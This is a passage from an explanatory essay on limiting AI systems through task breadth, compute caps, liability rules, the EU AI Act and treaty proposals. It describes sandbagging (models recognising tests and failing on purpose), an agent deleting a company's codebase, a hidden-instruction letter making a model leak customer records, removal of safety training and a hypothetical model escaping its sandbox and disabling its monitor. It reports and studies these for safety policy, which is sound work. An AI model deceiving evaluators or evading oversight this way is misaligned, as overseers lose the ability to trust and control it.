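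They also warn of a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads people to produce and consume more. If narrow systems made each task cheaper, for instance, companies might run so many more tasks that total use of computing power still rose. A resource cap would prevent that. But changing the aims of a whole economy is much harder than agreeing on a limit for AI, and a developer that takes safety seriously would still face competitors in the meantime.

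### Liability and purchasing rules

Governments can make limits more attractive by making firms pay for the harm their systems cause. Suppose the insurer's general model can look up customers' records, and a letter with hidden instructions could make it send some of them to a stranger. The expected harm to customers is $50,000 a year with the general model and $5,000 with the narrow classifier. If the insurer doesn't have to pay for that harm and reorganizes its departments twice, the general model is $33,000 cheaper over three years. If the insurer is fully liable, the three-year totals are $1,040,000 for the general model and $938,000 for the classifier, which makes the classifier $102,000 cheaper.

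Liability also leaves the insurer free to choose a cheaper solution, such as keeping the general model but removing its access to customer records. This would prevent most of the harm without a classifier.

Liability works best for harms that courts can trace to a firm and that the firm can afford. A developer worth $50 billion can't pay for a $1 trillion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent such a disaster. Compulsory insurance would help only as far as insurers could cover the loss. For the most extreme risks, Aguirre relies on compute caps instead.

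A public service that follows a purchasing rule and buys a more limited tool doesn't lose customers to a rival, but it does face pressure to save money. A review for the British government estimated that fully digitizing public services, partly through AI, could save more than £45 billion a year. A police force that follows Relins and Birks' rule may have to give up some of its share of those savings.

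Shared purchasing could reduce that cost. England and Wales have 43 regional police forces. If a narrow tool cost £4.3 million to develop, few forces would want to pay for it alone, but all 43 could split the cost at £100,000 each. A requirement to consider narrow tools first would also assure suppliers that there was a market for them. Purchasing rules can't help with the many tasks that lack suitable training data.

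## Which limits can an outsider check and enforce?

Permissions and training compute are the easiest limits for an outsider to check, and a mild decision rule inside the system is the hardest. Suppose a bank tells a regulator that its AI assistant knows nothing about hacking, can't move money, never chooses an extreme plan and took little computing power to train. The regulator could check some of these claims in an afternoon but might never be able to confirm the others.

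| Limit | What to measure | Who can measure it | How an error or evasion would show | How the check ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject restrictions | Answers to test questions, and the training data | Any user can test answers, but only the developer and its inspectors can see the data | Someone gets a forbidden answer that the testers didn't | Badly, since new prompts, tools or training can bring an ability out |
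| Action-scope restrictions | Permissions, connections and logs | The deploying company and its auditors | A forbidden action succeeds or appears in a log | Quickly, but repeating it is cheap |
| Satisficing or quantilizing | The code, the scores and the base distribution | Almost nobody but the developer | Perhaps only as a pattern over many decisions | It lasts until the next software update |
| Training-compute caps | Chips, running time, model size and amount of data | The developer, and regulators with chip records | Two separate estimates disagree | The count stays accurate, but the same count allows more ability each year |
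| Inference-compute caps | Operations per task or per second | Whoever runs the chips | Unexplained chip use, but little sign on private computers | Badly, as smaller computers become sufficient |

### Proving that an ability is absent

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power often have to produce a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder for AI. Aircraft engineers build to a specification, so they can trace what each part does, but AI developers discover what a model can do after training it. The evidence that a model can't do something therefore consists largely of failed attempts to make it do so.

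Repeated failures in testing do not prove that a model is incapable of a task. Suppose testers ask a model 1,000 times to write a working cyberattack, and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent, the testers can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 0.3%. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts would have a 37% chance of failing every attempt in this test, yet a criminal who tried 10,000 times could expect ten successes.

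Even the 0.3% figure applies only to people who ask the way the testers did. Someone with a cleverer prompt or a better tool might succeed far more often. For instance, long outside testing of Fable 5 had found no universal jailbreak, but a serious jailbreak emerged within weeks of the launch.

Models also increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues call for tests that still work when a model may be *sandbagging* (deliberately understating its abilities), and they describe behavior that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing. Suppose the model in the example recognized 90% of the tests and failed those on purpose. Only 100 of the 1,000 failures would then be evidence of inability, and the testers could be confident only that the true success rate was below about 3%. In practice, they couldn't make this correction because they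 wouldn't know how many tests the model had recognized.

Training data can provide better evidence. If a developer never trained a model on virology papers, that is a reason to think the model lacks virology knowledge, whether or not it is sandbagging. Filters like the one O'Brien and colleagues used take little compute, so an inspector could run one on a developer's data. The inspector would also have to confirm that the developer trained the model on that data. Even then, a strong model might work out some of what the missing papers contained.

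Both kinds of evidence are much less useful once someone changes the model. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a safety test of a published model doesn't carry over to the versions other people make from it. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an openly available model, for less than $200.

### Auditing permissions

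An auditor can check whether the bank's assistant is able to move money by looking up which systems its account can reach, then using that account to attempt a payment. The model takes no part in this test, so if the payment system rejects the attempt, the result doesn't depend on how much the model knows about banking or whether it recognizes tests.

Logs let the auditor check what happened between visits. Along with least privilege, Bengio and colleagues recommend traceable identity and auditability for AI agents, so that people can link each action to the agent that took it and reconstruct what that agent did. They note that some of their ten principles are already fairly easy to apply, while methods for managing groups of agents are still being researched.

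Groups of agents are harder to check because a permission can have indirect effects. Suppose an assistant can't make payments but can file refund requests, and a second program approves small refunds automatically. The assistant can then move money, although payments appear nowhere in its list of permissions. A bank with 20 agents has 190 pairs to check for such effects, as well as longer chains.

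An administrator can also add a permission right after an audit. Permission audits therefore have to be frequent or automatic, with logs that the agent can't alter. They also require access to the bank's systems, which a national regulator can demand but a foreign government or an ordinary customer usually can't.

### A decision rule that leaves no trace

A satisficer picks an acceptable plan, but a maximizer might pick the same one. An outsider who sees only the plan can't tell which rule produced it.

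An inspector with much more access could test whether a quantilizer keeps to its promised limit. With q = 1%, its choice should fall in the best 0.1% of the base distribution about one time in ten. The odds against ten independent choices in a row doing so are ten billion to one, so an inspector who saw this could conclude that the system was optimizing harder than promised. But the inspector would need the base distribution and the score of every option for real decisions, which few developers would want to hand over. A developer that intended to cheat could also follow the promised rule only during inspections.

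A developer could also easily change the rule from q = 1% to q = 0.001% by editing one number, without retraining the model, buying chips or changing permissions. Cryptographic records of the code that ran might reveal the edit if someone reviewed every new version. If the developer had instead trained the model to be mild, as Forethought proposes for risk aversion, the inspector would have no line of code to check and would have to rely on behavioral tests again.

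The company using the system may not know about a change either. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. A bank's system could pass an inspection and lose its mild decision rule the next day, without anyone at the bank changing anything.

### Counting operations

Training compute is easier to check because it can be estimated in two fairly independent ways. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed, running time and utilization (the share of their full speed they reach). The other uses the size of the model and the amount of training data.

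A developer that runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% of full speed uses about 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8.5 trillion tokens takes almost the same amount. If the developer claimed to have used only 2 trillion tokens, the estimate based on model size and training data would fall to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an inspector with the chip records could ask how the developer used the remaining chip time.

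The definition of an operation also needs care, because chips can do less precise arithmetic faster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the treaty proposal from Scher and colleagues, counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. A developer therefore couldn't halve its count by switching to 8-bit numbers. In five years, a model that stays below the same limit may be far more capable than one today, even though the count will be just as accurate.

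Whoever runs the chips can easily measure inference compute, since cloud companies already bill by use, but measuring it is much harder for anyone else. A customer with a limit of 10²¹ FLOP per task could split one task among ten accounts at different companies, and each company would see an ordinary customer. A customer with private chips might leave no record.

### How EU law combines breadth and compute

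The European Union's AI Act already uses several of these measures. Part of it restricts particular uses of AI, regardless of the computing power behind them. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the law bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It also sets stricter rules for high-risk uses such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, so the same model could be strictly regulated when used in recruitment but hardly regulated when used in a game.

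A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which it defines as displaying "significant generality" and being able to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act doesn't specify how many tasks that requires. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that a precise list of tasks isn't feasible and use compute as an indicator instead. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or produce images or video from text. The Commission included language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

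The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, so breadth can override the indicator in either direction. The guidelines give examples:

| What the developer trained the model to do | Training FLOP | Meets the indicator? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate text, using a broad range of writing | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
| Generate text, but with few abilities | 10²² | No | No |
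| Transcribe speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it can do little else |
| Play chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Model the weather | 10²⁴ | No | No |

A general-purpose model may also be classed as having *systemic risk*, which gives its developer extra duties such as testing the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against theft. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it, so the notice may be due before training starts. The notice includes the developer's own estimate of the training compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer made it.

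The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this group, but it has to supply the evidence and can't rely on safeguards. A model with classifiers that block dangerous biology questions, for example, still counts as being able to answer them. The Commission can also put a model below 10²⁵ FLOP in the group if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

These rules leave some gaps. The systemic-risk group contains only general-purpose models, so a model that only designs viral proteins would probably fall outside the rules however much compute its training took. The standard for systemic risk also refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As the best models improve, an older one could drop out of the group while remaining just as useful to a criminal.

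Compute is an especially poor guide to changes in a finished model. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. O'Brien and colleagues used about 0.05% of the original compute when they retrained their filtered models on the missing subject. They would have needed about 600 times as much to reach the Commission's threshold, although much smaller modifications can undo other safeguards.

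### What the EU can enforce in late 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It may lack the capacity to make full use of these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect.

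The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They urge the EU to become able to verify companies' compute use and test results.

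Restrictions on particular uses are arriving more slowly. The European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that amendments adopted in May postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The rules will now apply in two stages, in December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission hasn't yet asked for standards for general-purpose models and refers companies to a code of practice instead. The 10²⁵ FLOP presumption remains the EU's main numerical test for systemic risk, and Toh and Jain still cited it in September.

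### Who decides that a driving model is narrow?

A compute limit can still leave room for arguments about breadth. Scher and colleagues note that numerical limits prevent disputes over vague language, and compare theirs to a 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But a self-driving car might need more training than their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP allows, and they don't want to ban self-driving cars. Their draft therefore allows exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that officials consider safe, which means someone has to decide which projects qualify.

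Suppose a carmaker asks to train a driving model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Most of the data is video from cars, but a tenth of the compute, 5 × 10²³ FLOP, goes to text so that the car can read signs and talk to passengers. That is about 20 times what O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their language models and well above the Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model. The carmaker would be honest about its purpose but might also end up with a competent language model. Another company might want the language model from the start and add driving data to get the exemption.

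Testing the finished model would help, but the carmaker needs permission before training starts. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. An exemption brings this problem back. Scher (2025) also acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to tell benign AI from dangerous AI when checking compliance.

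Under the draft treaty, developers seeking approval for large training runs must submit all their code and data, and provide copies of the model during training if asked. The treaty's technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. If the body applied the same rules to the carmaker, it could cap the share of text in the training data and test a copy of the model at 10²⁴ FLOP before allowing the rest of the run.

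The exemption would also have to restrict later training. The draft lets anyone train a model without approval using less than 10²² FLOP, a limit about 800 times the compute O'Brien and colleagues used to retrain their models. The carmaker, or someone who stole its model, could turn the driving model into something broader while staying under that limit.

Under the draft, the head of the technical body judges whether an activity is safe, and any member of an executive council can veto the exemption. The council would initially consist of the United States and China. Another version, *Article IV* in If Anyone Builds It, instead requires a two-thirds vote of the council, so a single government that objects might be outvoted on a council of three or more. A veto protects better against a disguised general model, but it would also let a government hold back a foreign carmaker for commercial reasons.

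Toh and Jain propose sorting AI systems into tiers with different rules about who may use them, and they consider a similar choice about who should do the sorting. Developers could classify their own systems, which is quick but gives no independent check. Governments could set thresholds by law, which Toh and Jain consider authoritative but slow and coarse. They prefer an independent body that certifies systems using published tests and doesn't let a harmless declared purpose outweigh dangerous capabilities.

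That rule would suit the driving exemption, although the certifying body would still have to prove that an ability is absent, which is difficult. The EU can let developers make the first judgment because a mistake usually means that a company avoids some duties until the Commission notices. Under the treaty, a mistake could let a company train the kind of model the treaty is meant to prevent. A safer exemption would depend on the training data and the model's permitted outputs, and would be withdrawn if the carmaker changed either without approval.

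## Why do some researchers prefer one limit and others want both?

Researchers who worry most about misuse tend to favor limits on subjects and access, while those who worry about a system optimizing a flawed score tend to favor limits on optimization. People who expect capable systems to seek power often want both, because they don't trust either limit to be enough on its own. The choice also depends on whether ability spreads between fields, whether anyone can tell in time when optimization turns harmful, and whether competitors have to follow the same rule.

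### What people expect to go wrong

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) classify possible catastrophes by how they begin. A misaligned system might act on its own, people might use AI to do harm, an organization might fail, or competition might push companies to deploy systems unsafely. These routes may have different causes and need different safeguards. People can misuse a system that works exactly as its designers intended, and the harm can be severe even if the system has little autonomy.

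Someone who mainly fears an engineered pandemic has little use for a quantilizer. Filtering biology papers out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and restricting who can use a model both address that fear more directly. Toh and Jain assign each system to the highest tier that any of their criteria indicates, so a model specialized in biological design could face strict access rules even if it only answered questions.

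Maier and colleagues worry instead that the score the system optimizes leaves out much of what people want. Limiting the system to fewer subjects doesn't fix the score, so they want developers to stop optimizing early. Relins and Birks worry more about ordinary mistakes that nobody measures. They prefer narrow tools for police work partly because decades of research and practice have produced tested ways to deploy them safely. Their argument doesn't depend on AI ever seeking power.

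A system that takes power from people needs several things at once. Sienicki and Sienicki list capability, autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence and strategic competence, along with weak safeguards. Removing any one of these might be enough to prevent a takeover. But a system trying to get around its restrictions will look for the weakest one, so people who worry about this tend to want several restrictions.

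### Does ability in one field bring ability in others?

Drexler expected optimization to remove abilities that a task doesn't need. If he is right, developers can make a system extremely good at one job without making it dangerous elsewhere, and limiting it to a narrow task may be enough protection.

Yudkowsky is much more doubtful in *Limited AGI*. A general AI doesn't have one module for thinking about cars and another for planes, so nobody can set the two to different levels of ability. He makes a similar point about proposals to limit an AI's ambitions by removing its "drive" or "emotion", which assume that the system has such a part. Someone who agrees with him has reason to prefer limits that apply in every field, and he describes mild optimization as a very general limit of this sort.

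The evidence supports each view for different systems. Claude Mythos Preview became good at hacking through training in coding and reasoning, much as Yudkowsky would expect. AlphaFold became superhuman in its one field with about 1/100,000 of GPT-4's training compute, according to *Keep the Future Human*. Whether a field can be separated from others seems to depend largely on how much general reasoning the job requires. Predicting a protein's shape evidently requires very little, far less than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software.

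### Finding the turning point and binding rivals

Maier and colleagues believe that nobody can locate the point where optimization becomes harmful, but Deng and colleagues predicted it fairly well for two known loopholes. A developer who expects Deng and colleagues' method to work more widely could keep optimizing while watching for that point, without restricting the system's subjects or tools. A developer who doesn't expect this has a stronger reason to also restrict the system's actions, since read-only access protects a hospital's records even if training has gone too far.

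Some researchers prefer limits that people can count because the limits have to bind rivals. Aguirre separates AI development that governments must prohibit, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, from development they only need to manage. A company can escape a local ban by moving abroad, so he thinks a prohibition has to be international and its definitions as precise as possible. He therefore relies on compute caps to prevent superintelligence, and leaves harder judgments, such as whether a system is narrow, to liability law and national regulators. Scher and colleagues chose a numerical limit for similar reasons.

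A police force can buy a narrow tool, and a bank can stop its AI assistant from making payments, without the cooperation of rivals. People thinking about one organization can therefore choose limits that would be unworkable in a treaty.

### A small goal, low impact and mild optimization

Yudkowsky and other contributors to Arbital describe a task-directed AI that carries out a series of limited orders and can ask its users questions along the way. The design combines three limits: the system has a small goal that it can finish, it optimizes mildly, and it has *low impact*, which means it avoids large changes of any kind to the world. They hope that a "large" change is easier to define than a "bad" one.

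*Mild optimization* explains why each limit needs the others, using the order to paint one car pink:

| Limit used alone | What could still happen | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Small goal | The system uses enormous resources to make success slightly more certain | Mild optimization lets it stop, and low impact rules out the resource use |
| Low impact | It drives side effects toward zero and exploits a flaw in how they are measured | Mild optimization puts less pressure on the measure |
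| Mild optimization | It settles on an easy plan that also paints galaxies | Low impact rules out the plan |

A flawed measure of impact could lead to strange behavior. For example, if the system counts people's surprise as a side effect, it might alter their memories so that nobody notices the pink car.

The contributors recommend trying to make each part safe by itself, then assuming that it has a flaw and designing the other parts to keep the system safe anyway. Mildness is meant as a fallback, so developers shouldn't knowingly leave a flaw in the impact measure and rely on mildness to make up for it.

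All three limits have trouble with delegation, because building a second AI that optimizes hard might look like an easy, small change until that AI starts work. The contributors want a system's limit to include the optimization done by anything the system creates, but they have no finished method for measuring this. They also thought the problem would be hard to demonstrate with the machine learning of the time. Demonstrating it should be easier now, since Bengio and colleagues describe programming agents that hand work to subagents.

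The design also leaves a lot of power with the user. A system that carries out any small order will carry out harmful ones too, unless somebody restricts which subjects it covers or who can use it.

### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

Aguirre thinks the most acute danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (covering many tasks) and high intelligence (doing those tasks well). Autonomy and generality both belong to task breadth, with autonomy closest to action scope. Intelligence is mostly a result of optimization. His proposed safety rules get stricter as a system becomes strong in more of the three:

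| Strong in | Example | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | AlphaFold (intelligence); GPT-4 (generality) | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | MuZero, a game-playing program (generality and intelligence) | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | None when he wrote | Approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk and an off switch that nobody can remove |
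| Any number, but above his compute caps | – | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Regulation takes years, so Aguirre would change liability law first. Someone harmed by a product often has to show that the maker was at fault. For systems strong in all three properties, he wants *strict* liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were careful. He compares this to the strict liability that already applies to transporting explosives and radioactive waste. Liability would also be *joint and several*, so every company responsible for the product would be liable, and the companies would divide the damages among themselves. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and a judge could order dangerous training to stop.

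A developer could return to ordinary liability through one of several *safe harbors*:

- **Weak:** the system performs below human experts at its intended tasks.
- **Narrow:** it has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks.
- **Passive:** it can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.
- **Small:** it uses at most a tenth of the compute that the caps allow.
- **Guaranteed:** its developer can show that it is safe and controllable, or that the expected harm is negligible.

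The developer would have to make the case to an agency or an approved auditor, though a credible compute estimate would be enough for the "small" exemption.

These exemptions give developers more freedom than the task-directed design, which needs all its limits together. A company could sell an autonomous, highly capable accounting agent if it kept the agent narrow, or a highly capable general adviser if it kept the adviser passive. Each company would presumably give up whichever property its customers value least, but the compute caps would still apply to both systems.

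The scheme addresses loss of control much better than misuse. A model that designs viruses on request is both narrow and passive, and either trait could qualify it for a safe harbor. Aguirre accepts in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher safety tier anyway, but his draft liability rules don't include that exception.

The most dangerous category is probably no longer empty. Claude Fable 5.2 is arguably strong in all three properties, given its 30-hour mathematical proof and its work in physics and electronics. Aguirre hoped that liability would discourage companies from building such systems. It would now have to give them a reason to withdraw or restrict products they already sell.

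### What the Singapore Consensus adopted

Bengio and colleagues reproduce Aguirre's diagram in the 2026 Singapore Consensus and agree that systems with all three properties are the hardest to align or control. They contrast these with a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. The car would be highly autonomous and intelligent, but they consider the risk of it escaping human control negligible because it could do little except drive.

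They name a research direction for limiting each property. Sandboxing limits autonomy, and unlearning limits generality. To limit intelligence, developers would match a system's ability to the difficulty and danger of the job.

The earlier edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), called for ways to train systems that lack agency altogether, whereas the 2026 edition concentrates on containing agents. By then, companies had deployed many more agents, and some had caused damage, including one that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025.

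Bengio and colleagues endorse research in the three directions but don't adopt Aguirre's liability rules. They also warn that existing methods are "not always reliable or competitive". Unlearning is probably the least reliable of the three because it is easy to undo.

### Which of these properties raises risk?

Burden and Hernández-Orallo tried to define similar properties precisely enough to measure. In their 2020 position paper, an agent moves around a grid and has to reach a goal within a fixed number of steps. Some squares are pits that trap the agent until the episode ends. They define a grid's difficulty as the probability that an agent moving at random would fail.

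When an agent's success rate is plotted against difficulty, *capability* is the area under the curve and *generality* is how steeply the curve drops. Suppose one agent solves every grid in the easier half of the range and none in the harder half, while another solves half the grids at every difficulty. They are equally capable, but the first is far more general because it has no gaps among the easy problems. Generality here means consistency up to a certain difficulty, not the number of subjects a system covers.

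*Control* means the agent's control over its own behavior, not human control over the agent. The measure is

control = maximum entropy − entropy of the squares the agent visits

where entropy is a measure of unpredictability. Risk is the probability of falling into a pit.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that capability and generality usually raise risk, while control lowers it. A more capable agent may find solutions that its designers can't anticipate, and a more general one takes longer to check. In an environment with pits, an agent with more control wanders less, so it should enter fewer of them. But the researchers also point out that incompetent systems can be dangerous, and that knowing an assistant will handle every easy task is reassuring.

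These are arguments, not experimental results, and the one about control has a gap. The measure includes only grids where the agent succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the researchers choose δ. An agent stuck in a pit can't succeed, so the probability that it gets stuck on each of those grids is at most δ. If δ is small, any serious danger must come from the grids that the measure leaves out.

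A follow-up paper by Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, reports measurements from SafeLife, a grid world based on John Conway's Game of Life. An agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares and then leaving through an exit. Damage to the living patterns already there doesn't affect its score. The researchers measured that damage by comparing the world after the agent acted with a simulation in which the agent never existed. On their scale, 0 means the agent disturbed nothing and 1 means it destroyed everything.

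They trained agents with two common reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, and tested each agent on 13,000 episodes:

| Agent | Average share of possible reward | Average side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| DQN, 5 million training steps | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| DQN, 30 million steps | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| PPO, 5 million steps | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| PPO, 30 million steps | 0.70 | 0.24 |

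More training raised the reward but didn't consistently reduce the damage. The safest agent had the second-lowest reward. Among PPO's episodes, damage increased with reward up to a reward of about 0.4, then gradually decreased at higher rewards, and episodes with the maximum reward did very little damage. The researchers suspect that the worst damage happens when an agent only partly knows what to do.

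If that pattern holds elsewhere, stopping training early could leave a system competent enough to do damage but not to avoid it. This is almost the reverse of what Maier and colleagues fear. Both views can be right, because the damage in SafeLife came mostly from clumsiness, and the score had no flaw for the agents to exploit. The levels may also explain some of the pattern, since an agent that finds an easy solution leaves before it can break much.

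A later study by Burden and others, *How Sure to Be Safe?*, suggests another way to limit a system. Agents switched to a safer policy whenever their confidence fell below a threshold, which improved the trade-off between performance and side effects. This rule restricts actions only when the agent is unsure, so it should reduce performance less than a permanent restriction would, but it won't stop an agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing.

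### Can one limit replace the other?

A system built from narrow services isn't necessarily narrow itself. Suppose one service finds people's email addresses, a second writes persuasive letters and a third sends mail. None of them could run a fraud alone, but a program that connects them could.

Aguirre wants people to build broad systems from limited parts. No single part would come close to human-level general AI, and people would be able to follow what passes between the parts. Only the whole system would be both highly general and highly capable. In this design, safety comes from human oversight of the connections, and keeping the parts narrow mainly makes that oversight easier.

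Testing the parts separately isn't enough, as Bengio and colleagues illustrate with self-driving cars. A car that has learned to drive safely among people might be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave a little differently from people. Small errors also add up in long chains. If a job passes through 20 services and each is right 97% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 54% of the time.

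Rules for narrow systems therefore need to cover combinations of those systems too. Aguirre's speed cap does this, because it treats connected networks as one system. His exemption for narrow systems would need to do the same, or a company could claim it separately for each part of a very broad product.

Limiting one property can also fail because, as Aguirre concedes, pushing any of the three very hard tends to increase the others. He also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Language models already have this problem. A fairly short program can turn a model from an adviser into an agent by passing its answers to software tools, returning the results and prompting it for the next step. Aguirre suggests training models that are poor at planning, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do, but customers often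 want help with planning and deciding what to do.

Adding autonomy can also make misuse easier. Bengio and colleagues report that a model is often more likely to comply with harmful requests when it runs as an agent than when it runs as a chatbot. A developer that tests only the chatbot could therefore underestimate the agent's risk.

A limit on optimization is also a poor substitute for a limit on what the system can do, since it does little to prevent misuse or ordinary mistakes. One limit can replace another only when it is very strict. For example, AlphaFold doesn't need a rule against sending money because it can only produce protein structures.

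### Do combined limits add safety or mostly cost?

The case for combining limits is that every one of them must then fail before the system causes harm. Suppose a system has three safeguards and each fails in 10% of dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, all three fail in only 0.1% of those situations.

But the failures may have a common cause. A model that is very good at finding software flaws might escape its sandbox, disable its monitor and alter the code that keeps it mild. If a common cause like this defeats all three safeguards in 5% of dangerous situations, the combined failure rate is at least 5%, or 50 times what it would be if the failures were independent. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that blocking one route to catastrophe doesn't settle the overall risk until someone has checked for other routes and shared weaknesses. Combining different kinds of limit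 helps most here, because a missing network cable, for example, doesn't fail for the same reasons as a filter on training data.

The loss of usefulness can compound in the same way. If each of three limits rules out a fifth of the jobs that customers want done, and the limits affect unrelated jobs, only about 51% of the jobs remain. If they all rule out the same jobs, 80% remain. Each limit also needs its own tests, staff and records. A developer facing unrestricted competitors may drop whichever limit annoys customers most.

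Sometimes one limit lets developers relax another safeguard. On shorter tasks, for example, a quantilizer can optimize harder at the same total risk. An agent that can't reach the payment system may need less monitoring, which saves money and reduces delays.

Aguirre expects compute caps to help narrow systems in this way. Building a product from separate parts that people can understand may take more engineering than training one enormous network, so companies have little reason to do it. If a cap ruled out the enormous network, building from separate parts would become the practical choice, as long as the cap also applied to competitors.
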